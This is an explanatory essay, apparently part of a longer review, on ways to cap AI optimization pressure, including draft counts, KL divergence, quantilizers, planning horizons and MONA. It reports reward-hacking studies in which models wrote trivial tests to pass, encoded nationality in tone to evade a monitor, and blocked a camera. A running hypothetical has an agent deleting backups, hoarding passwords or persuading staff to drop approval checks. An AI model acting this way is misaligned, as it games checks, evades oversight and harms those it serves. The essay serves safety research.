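In another experiment, models had to write fast programs for graphics chips and revise them using feedback from tests. Over five rounds, the share of correct programs generally rose in CUDA, a common language for this work, but fell in TVM IR, a much rarer one. On the harder problems with small inputs, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 33 to 44 percent in CUDA and from 65 to 35 percent in TVM IR. At a comparable budget, revising step by step generally beat drawing five independent candidates and combining what they showed. So the value of five attempts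 depended on the language and on whether each attempt could build on the last.

In the remaining experiment, the models wrote 20 such programs for each of ten input sizes. The best internal settings depend on the size, but the models kept using the same few. For matrix multiplication, three settings accounted for up to 78 percent of the programs, and telling the models to pay attention to the size made no measurable difference. Twenty samples may therefore contain only a few distinct ideas.

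Redko and colleagues cautiously attribute these results to knowledge fixed in training. Only the developers know what the models trained on, and the CUDA and TVM IR tasks differed in more than the language. Whatever the cause, the results cast doubt on n as a cap. A model whose training favours the right kind of solution may need one attempt where another needs hundreds, and training can equally favour a harmful plan.

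### When the count is a meaningful limit

For a fixed model, scorer and task, with independent samples, n means something definite. A larger n is then stronger selection, and a company can calculate a cap from the risk it will accept. If ε is the highest acceptable chance of picking a disastrous plan, then

n ≤ ln(1 − ε) / ln(1 − p).

The company first has to estimate p, which it could do by having people read 3,000 plans that the model drafts in a test. If none is disastrous, p is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, and a cap of ten drafts keeps the risk for one task under 1 percent. The readers would have to recognize every disastrous plan, including kinds that nobody had thought of, though they would at least have the plan in front of them. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt. With the more capable model, the readers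 would find a deletion in roughly one of every twenty drafts.

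## Divergence from a base policy

A count of drafts measures selection only when an agent chooses among separate drafts. Further training, new instructions and revision also change which plans a model produces, but they leave no drafts to count. A divergence covers all these cases because it measures how far one probability distribution is from another, whatever caused the difference. Here, the two distributions are the agent's current behavior and its base policy.

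Developers already control one such number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a language model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the usual safeguard, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. Developers often adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a target, which is close to capping it.

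### Calculating the divergence

For a policy π and a base policy π₀,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln(π(x) / π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible output x. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the agent sometimes produces an output that the base policy never would, the divergence is infinite.

Suppose that training raises the first cloud model's chance of proposing to delete the backups from 0.1 percent to 10 percent and leaves the relative frequencies of the other plans alone. Then

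KL = 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 nats.

The deletion has become 100 times as likely, but the divergence is small because nine plans in ten are as ordinary as before.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which for 16 drafts is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit the proof to Beirami and colleagues, who assumed a finite set of outputs with no ties in reward. Mroueh later relaxed the condition on ties. The bound depends only on n, so it is 1.84 nats for both cloud models, even though choosing the best of 16 drafts leads the first to delete the backups 1.6 percent of the time and the more capable one 56 percent.

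### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit selection, called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's plans by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the best 1 percent. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing the objective when the base policy is a model of what that person would do.

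The attraction is a guarantee that covers harms nobody has listed. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy gives to plan a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer gives to it, and c(a) the harm it would do. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q. The proof then takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every plan a,

so Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

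Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. The cloud bill example reaches this limit. Deletion ranks highest, so a 1 percent quantilizer keeps all of its probability and raises it from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. With the more capable model, the top 1 percent of plans are all deletions.

The proof assumes that c(a) is never negative, that the agent samples from the base policy, and that it makes a single decision. The guarantee is of little use unless the base policy's own expected harm is small.

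The first assumption excludes hidden benefits. A quantilizer might miss such a benefit by dropping a plan that saves little money but also closes a security hole, because the ranking counts only the savings. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that without this assumption, which policy has the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the effects omitted by the proxy can be. If they can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either plain imitation or full optimization offers a better one. If they have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

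The method does well when its assumptions hold. With the earlier dollar figures for the first cloud model, a quantilizer's average benefit peaks at about $1,360, when q is about one third, compared with a peak of about $1,200 for best-of-n. With the more capable model, the quantilizer loses money at every q. It loses the least at q = 1, where it only imitates the base policy.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with misleading scores, using recordings of human play as the base policy. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although its real task was to travel. The quantilizers beat agents trained purely on the misleading score in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, at q = 1 percent, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including video pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee.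 The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings and only approximated the top fraction, so the results are better evidence about the difficulty of building a quantilizer than about the proof.

A quantilizer's protection comes from its base policy. A common criticism is that a quantilizer merely limits an optimizer's output, since an optimizer that can only name one of 100 random drafts has about 6.6 bits of choice and performs about as well as a 1 percent quantilizer. The comparison is correct, and best-of-100 comes with the same guarantee because it can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy. But 6.6 bits of choice among ordinary drafts is much safer than 6.6 bits typed freely into a system where a short code might start anything. MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer might satisfy its objective by starting another agent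 that maximizes without limit, but rarely will if the base policy rarely does.

A cap on KL gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does. A 1 percent quantilizer diverges from its base policy by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But some policies within 4.6 nats of the first cloud model's policy delete the backups 75 percent of the time. KL averages over outputs, so a policy can use almost all of the allowed divergence to make one plan more likely. A quantilizer limits the ratio of new to old probability for each plan separately.

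### Equal divergence, unequal optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning in 2022. A large reward model stood in for human judges, so the researchers could track true quality while they optimized against smaller, less accurate reward models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

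R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to bring the answers to their peak quality, and far more to spoil them. With best-of-n, the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced. A cap strict enough for best-of-n might therefore stop reinforcement learning before it improves the answers. The researchers concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize, because some changes add divergence without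 affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior. In the first cloud model, for example, best-of-16 selection by savings has a divergence of 1.84 nats and deletes the backups 1.6 percent of the time. A policy aimed at the deletion could do so 36 percent of the time at the same divergence.

A developer who always uses the same method may still be able to rely on KL. When the researchers varied the size of the language model, true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, though a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula.

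How large the allowance should be depends on how good the proxy is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed divergence, M the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

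σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once the divergence K passes the logarithm of the amount of useful data, further divergence can't raise this limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises that threshold by only about 6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how gains depend on data by training small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable quality rose roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, both for best-of-n and for a reweighting of the same answers that imitates reinforcement learning. The exact shape is uncertain because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model.

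For the cloud account, this rule could set the allowance far too high. It assumes that the proxy's errors come from too little data, but more invoices wouldn't show that the company needs its backups.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors under the base policy have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Another policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

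An example shows why. Suppose that a base plan scores above t with probability 1/t², so that one plan in a trillion scores above a million. A new policy picks such a plan once in 10,000 runs and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 100 to the average score, but costs only about

0.0001 · ln(0.0001 / 0.000000000001) ≈ 0.002 nats.

If the high scores are errors, true quality stays near the base policy's despite all this reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the agent in their theorem need only be useless, not harmful. "Catastrophic" fits better when the harms have a heavy tail. By the same calculation, a policy 0.002 nats from the base could then cause a million-dollar loss once in 10,000 runs.

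Replacing the penalty with a hard cap may not help. Kwa and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that an agent at its KL limit can raise its score most efficiently by making its rare exploits more extreme. It can make room for this under the limit by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers.

Their own tests provide part of the reply. The scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text that the larger model overrated found only modest scores, and the text was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have required 13 nats of divergence. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. A bounded reward also rules out the problem as stated. But these are small reward models from 2024 or earlier, and agents now pursue other objectives, such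 as revenue, that may well have heavier tails. In the cloud bill example, the proxy is bounded because the company can't save more than it spends, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the loss that doesn't appear on the invoice has no such bound.

The main repair penalizes rare outputs more steeply. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ π(x)² / π₀(x) − 1,

so making a plan 100 times as likely costs far more than under KL, where only the logarithm of 100 enters. The difference is enormous in the heavy-tailed example.

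| Policy compared with its base | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, deletes backups 10% of the time | 0.37 | 9.8 | 100 |
| First model, always deletes backups | 6.9 | 999 | 1,000 |
| First model, always claims the unnoticed discount | 6.9 | 999 | 1,000 |
| More capable model, always deletes backups | 3.0 | 19 | 20 |
| Heavy-tailed example | 0.002 | 10,000 | 100 million |

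In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) place all three measures on one scale, the Rényi divergence of order α. Order 1 gives KL, order 2 gives ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits. They prove that limiting a divergence of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite in cases where limiting KL does not. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, limiting higher-order divergences restrained extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to true quality than limiting KL did.

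These measures help against rare extremes, but like a penalty on unusual answers, none of them can tell the harmless discount from the deletion.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Unlike a chatbot's answer, which ends the task, an agent's action changes the situation in which it acts next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that penalizing only divergence in actions can therefore fail. In a simulation of diabetes care, the agent chose insulin doses, and its proxy objective put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stayed close to it in its actions, but over time the patients' blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

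Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the policies' occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits over a run. They also replace KL with chi-squared. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and each reward is measured in its own standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The agent may not visit any state that the base policy never visits. When the right-hand side is above zero, the agent is sure to do better than the base policy.

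In the diabetes environment, where scores closer to zero are better, the base policy scored −72.6 and an agent with no penalty scored −599. A KL penalty on actions brought the score back to −73.4, no better than the base policy. A chi-squared penalty on states and actions brought it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. Occupancy penalties also did best in the three other multi-step environments. But Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way.

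The theorem gives a penalty strength based on r, but an estimate of r from sampled plans can be badly wrong. With the earlier dollar figures and a saving of $3,000 from the deletion, r, the correlation between the first cloud model's savings and the company's true benefit, is about 0.07. The one plan in 1,000 that includes the deletion accounts for nearly all of the mismatch. An engineer who checks 100 sampled plans has a 90 percent chance of seeing no deletion. If none appears, the savings and benefits in the sample agree perfectly, so the engineer estimates r = 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

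Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown and train the agent against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. In five environments, their agents did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and their average results varied less as the correlation changed. A cautious developer can set r low, but the method still gives no guarantee about states that the base policy never visits, because the correlation is measured only over states that it does visit. For example, if a cloud account's backups have never been missing, the base policy has never visited the state that follows their deletion.

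### Divergence over a whole run

For a language-model chatbot, penalties on actions and on occupancy measures are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train agents over long conversations or with tools, and a cap has to handle that case.

The total KL over a run is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of deleting the backups at each step. Over 200 steps, the chance that it deletes them at some point is 18 percent. Raising the rate to 1 percent adds only 0.014 nats per step, but the chance over the run becomes 87 percent. A limit that looks strict for a single step can therefore allow a large change in behavior over a run.

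The quantilizer's guarantee also weakens with repetition, which MIRI lists as a known problem. If an agent picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps, the bound on harm doubles at each step and ends up about a million times higher. An agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but it must then commit to a plan before seeing how the first steps turn out.

A limit on the total has the opposite fault, because the total grows with length even when the agent does nothing dangerous. If training changes the model's wording by an average of 0.001 nats per token, an agent that writes 20,000 tokens while checking for idle machines accumulates 20 nats. One that deletes the backups after 500 tokens accumulates half a nat from wording, plus the divergence from the deletion itself. A cap on total divergence therefore has much the same problem as a cap on tokens.

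The distance between texts is also a poor guide to how much their effects differ. If the more capable model opens 1 percent of its reports with a greeting, training it to do so every time produces a divergence of 4.6 nats, while training it to delete the backups every time produces 3.0. A command that clears old logs may differ by a single word from one that clears backups, and if the base policy already assigns both words a reasonable probability, switching between them adds little divergence.

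An engineer could use occupancy measures to compare what happens to the account instead of what the agent writes. The greeting would then add nothing to the divergence. But the engineer has to decide what to include in the description of a state. If the description lists only running machines and monthly cost, an account without backups looks like a slightly cheaper version of the same account. The distribution is also hard to estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to tell the two policies' states apart, which took many simulated runs. A company with one live account would need a realistic copy of it for those runs.

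### Which base policy?

Divergence has the same problem as bits of optimization because it also depends on the default it is measured against. A policy that always chooses the deletion diverges by about 10 bits from the first model's base policy but by only 4.3 bits from the more capable model's. Any single cap therefore gives the more capable model a larger effective allowance, because its base policy is already more dangerous.

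The problem grows if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose a developer requires every new model to stay within 1 nat of the previous one. Over three releases, the chance of deletion could go from 0.1 percent to 5, 50 and then 100 percent, with divergences of 0.15, 0.83 and 0.69 nats. Every release passes, though the last model is 6.9 nats from the first. A 1-nat cap measured from the first model would have held the chance of deletion to 22 percent, which is still bad, but that limit would stay the same for later releases.

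Developers have practical reasons to move the baseline. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied training runs that periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model. The resets led training towards regions where the reward model was more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues also trained models to seek such regions directly by penalizing steep changes in the reward, which worked better than a KL penalty on several tasks. Resets can help training, but they complicate a cap on divergence because the same value is measured from a different model after each reset.

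The alternative is a fixed baseline that is the same for every model. MIRI's example is a distribution of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. For a cloud account, a human baseline would probably be fairly safe, because experienced administrators seldom delete all the backups to save money. But nobody can write down the probability of every plan an administrator might choose, so a company would have to train a model to imitate administrators. The cap would then depend on how well that model estimates the probability of rare actions, which have the fewest recordings. The recordings may also omit precautions people take, such as phoning a colleague before a risky command. And an agent may need to write harmless scripts that no administrator would write, and the measure would assign these an extremely low probability.

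Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare capable agents with a policy that contains no information about its surroundings or about what people want. One of their examples is a coding agent for an electricity grid. Acting at random, it might cause small disruptions, but it would need competence to get a change accepted, let alone to cause a disaster. Their argument helps explain why the more capable cloud model is a bad baseline, since its base policy already includes the skill that makes it dangerous. But a baseline with no knowledge is unusable for a cap. A policy that always types one particular 50-character command diverges by about 228 nats from one that types at random from 95 possible characters, so a cap that allowed any useful command would also allow any harmful one of the same length.

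An older language model is the most practical fixed baseline. A company can keep a copy, run it on new tasks and calculate the exact probability it assigns to a given text. It can also have people read the older model's plans, as they would to set a cap on drafts, and the estimate stays valid for that task when a newer model arrives. However, an older model also assigns low probability to skilled plans. The newer model may find a discount that the older one would propose once in a million drafts, and claiming that discount would then measure as more extreme than deleting the backups.

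The company can keep most of the advantage by having the older model draft the plans, the newer model rank them by savings, and a program pick at random from the top third. As long as the newer model only ranks the plans and doesn't rewrite them, the chance of deletion stays at or below 0.3 percent, however capable that model becomes. The company is limited, though, to plans that the older model would produce.

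## Planning horizon and search effort

Suppose an agent keeps an administrator password it no longer needs, because the password might be useful next year. This takes one step and very few tokens, and the base policy may do it often, so caps on tokens, steps, drafts and divergence would all allow it. The worrying part is the agent's planning horizon, or how far into the future consequences still affect its choice.

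Three other quantities are easy to confuse with the planning horizon. Lookahead depth is the number of future actions an agent works through before it takes the first one. Search effort is how many alternatives it compares, and how thoroughly. Running time is how long it works.

In the cloud account, any of the four can be large while the others are small. An agent that minimizes the bill over three years might sign a three-year contract because the price list shows that it's cheaper. Its horizon is long, but it has simulated nothing and compared only two prices. Another agent might work through a 40-command server move in detail, although its objective covers only effects that arrive by tonight. A third might run all year and look for idle machines every morning, each time minimizing only that day's charges.

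### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon sounds like a planning horizon, but it is none of these four quantities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to finish tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs each model on the same set. It then fits a curve that predicts success from the human time t, which one can write as

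P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance on tasks that take a person 4 hours.

The result describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. The number of tasks doesn't count either, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Deleting the backups might take an administrator a minute, so a model with a horizon of a few minutes could easily do it.

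The horizon has grown quickly. The 2025 paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 it added an estimate of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so the Mythos figure is best read as a lower bound.

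*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff found none of the results useful.

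Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50 percent threshold a low bar and points out that the 80 percent horizons are much shorter. The 80 percent figure also has a weakness, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. METR (2026) notes that improvement on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon by flattening the whole curve.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rose. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

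The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded unaided on 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's measurements greatly overstate the length of the tasks that agents can handle in real research. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

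The time horizon describes a model's record on a set of tasks, so it can't change during a run, which is a more basic limitation for a cap. A company could use it to decide which models get access to the cloud account, but not to find out what a particular agent is planning there.

### Four kinds of agent

Planning horizon and search effort vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Light search | Heavy search |
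|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Deletes the backups because it is the first big saving the agent thinks of | Tries thousands of odd billing requests until one exploits a fault and credits the account today |
| Long horizon | Keeps a spare password out of a habit of saving resources for later | Compares hundreds of year-long plans and picks one that starts by persuading staff to drop their approval checks |

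A cap on search effort would restrain the two agents in the right-hand column, and a cap on planning horizon would restrain the two in the bottom row. Neither cap would prevent the deletion, because it needs no search and its benefit appears on the next invoice.

The agent with the spare password is hard to catch because it may not be planning when it acts. If training rewarded it for saving resources in thousands of tasks, it may save them out of habit, without considering why. A supervisor who reads its reasoning will then find no plan for next year, and the agent may not have one. A developer could have prevented the habit by not rewarding its later benefits during training, but telling the finished agent to think only about this month might not remove it.

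Most people would call the agent in the bottom right the most dangerous of the four. A limit on best-of-n drafts would also affect it more than the others, provided it writes its plans as separate drafts. The agent looking for a billing fault may make even more attempts, but its requests go to a real system, where an ordinary log would record them.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning gives the planning horizon an exact form. Developers choose a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and train the agent to maximize

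r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and rₖ is the reward k steps later. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its value, and a reward ten steps away for 35 percent.

Call the sum of all the weights S. Everything after the first weight is the same series multiplied by γ, so S = 1 + γS, and therefore

S = 1 / (1 − γ).

The effective horizon is 1 step when the discount factor γ is 0, 10 steps when γ is 0.9, and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

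Rewards beyond the effective length still count. The share of the total weight that lies n or more steps ahead is γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99, about 37 percent lies beyond the 100-step effective length. A large enough reward can also outweigh any discount. With γ = 0.9, a reward of one million that is 100 steps away counts as much as an immediate reward of about 27.

A shorter horizon can make the cloud agent more dangerous. Suppose that deleting the backups saves $3,000 this month, that a disk failure a year later costs $100,000, and that the agent's objective, unlike the invoice, includes both. If each step is a month, the deletion is worth

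3,000 − 100,000 · γ¹².

With an effective horizon of ten months (γ = 0.9), the future loss counts as about $28,000, so the agent keeps the backups. It deletes them if the effective horizon is two months (γ = 0.5), because the loss then counts as only $24. The agent switches from deleting the backups to keeping them at about four months. But a longer horizon protects the company only if the objective includes the loss. An agent whose objective counts only invoices has no reason to keep the backups at any value of γ.

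Language-model agents raise two further difficulties. The discount factor is used in training, so a company that rents a finished model has no such setting to lower. It also sets the horizon in steps rather than time, so a ten-step horizon might cover a minute when the agent is reading files and most of a year when it acts once a month.

### How much search a distant goal needs

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) show in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that a distant goal often doesn't require a lot of search. To study why reinforcement learning solves some environments easily and fails in others, they based their analysis on a deliberately simple algorithm.

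At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times. It then averages the total rewards and takes the first action of the best sequence. If an episode has T steps with A possible actions at each, this requires

T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. The effective horizon is the exponent

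H = k + log_A m,

for the k and m that make it smallest while still giving the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It combines lookahead depth, k, with the number of trials needed to judge what lies beyond that depth.

H depends mainly on how the environment gives out rewards. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as large as T, and the algorithm has to try nearly every sequence. If every correct action earns a point immediately, H hardly depends on T. H stays just as small if the environment adds up those points and gives the total at the end. An episode that starts with a correct action still earns more on average, even when the remaining actions are random, so the algorithm can choose well with a lookahead depth of one.

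For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game, the worst-case formula gives a requirement of more than 10²⁵ steps of experience, but two standard learning algorithms each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective horizon for this task is at most 10.2. PPO, one of the two algorithms, found the best policy in 95 of 155 games and puzzles. In those 95, the experience PPO needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with requirements calculated from the effective horizon and 0.24 with those from the worst-case formula.

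A scheme on the cloud account might take ten steps, with ten options at each. If only the finished scheme gives any sign of success, an agent without other clues has ten billion sequences to search. If the agent can see after each step whether it chose correctly, 100 trials are enough. A cap of 1,000 trials would therefore almost certainly prevent the scheme in the first case but not in the second, although the goal is ten steps away in both.

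Nobody could calculate H for a live cloud account. To calculate it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of each environment's states, sometimes more than 100 million of them, and they studied only deterministic environments. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to stochastic ones. H also depends on the policy that finishes the trials. If that policy is pretrained rather than random, even a distant goal may take little search.

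### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), is the most direct attempt to limit the planning horizon. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then pass it.

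Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits the early step with the later reward. MONA sets the discount factor to zero, so each action earns only

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. The overseer must judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

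Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nothing checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

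In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh applicant it described the gap between income and expenses favorably, and for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little money was left over. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

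The third was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both, while the MONA agent scored once, as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons in between. Unlike discounting, these horizons ignored all rewards after a fixed number of steps. The longer the horizon, the more often the agent blocked the camera. But when the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

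For a candidate cap, this is unusually direct evidence that lowering the measured quantity lowers the danger. But the environments are small, and Farquhar and colleagues designed them to encourage multi-step gaming. The two that used language models had only two steps per episode.

MONA's main drawback is the loss of good strategies that the overseer can't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In early 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks it addresses were still limited.

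MONA's protection also disappears if approval depends on real outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The agent again learned to slip nationality past the monitor. An overseer who waits to see whether an action works before approving it brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

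A short planning horizon does not discourage gaming that takes only one step, because the reward arrives at once. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write a program that lists the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can usually detect one-step gaming more easily than multi-step gaming, and they advise making steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

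The cloud agent could delete the backups in two steps or one. In two steps, it first changes a storage rule so that all backups count as expired, then runs the routine command that clears expired files. Ordinary training would credit the rule change with the $3,000 saving. Under MONA, the rule change brings no reward by itself, and an overseer who sees no good reason for it will not approve it. In one step, the agent deletes the backups directly. The saving is immediate, so only the overseer's disapproval can discourage the agent, which depends on the overseer realizing what the backups are for. Using smaller steps doesn't help, because a single command is already about as small as a step can be.

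MONA also changes only what this stage of training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's argument that a model might pursue goals it acquired in some other way. For example, a model that already had a habit of collecting passwords might keep doing so.

### How far ahead language models plan

If researchers could measure how far ahead a finished model plans, a company could check the planning horizon without relying on the developer's training method. Several recent studies have looked for signs of planning in language models' internal activity, usually by training a simple predictor, called a probe, to guess the model's later output from its earlier internal state.

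*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used a probe to try to predict up to eight tokens ahead in models reasoning step by step. For each of the next two tokens, the probe's five best guesses included the correct one more than half the time. It could predict further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. The study found little sign that models form a precise overall plan early in their reasoning.

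*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that planning horizon depends on the task. It trained models on artificial grammars and on finding paths through a network, then measured how much information the computation before an output contained about the model's later decisions. This information faded within a few tokens for the grammars but persisted or grew for path finding, which makes sense because a wrong first turn can spoil the route.

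These figures depend on how far ahead researchers chose to look, so they aren't limits on how far a model can plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a probe that could predict four tokens ahead in GPT-2 and another that found moves up to three turns ahead in a chess program. It points out that researchers in such studies fix the distance in advance, which means a probe built to look eight tokens ahead can't discover a plan for the next hundred.

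A model's ability to predict its own later output doesn't prove that it plans ahead, although *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) treats it as evidence of planning. Some text is predictable to anyone, even if nobody planned it. For example, most readers know which word follows "ladies and".

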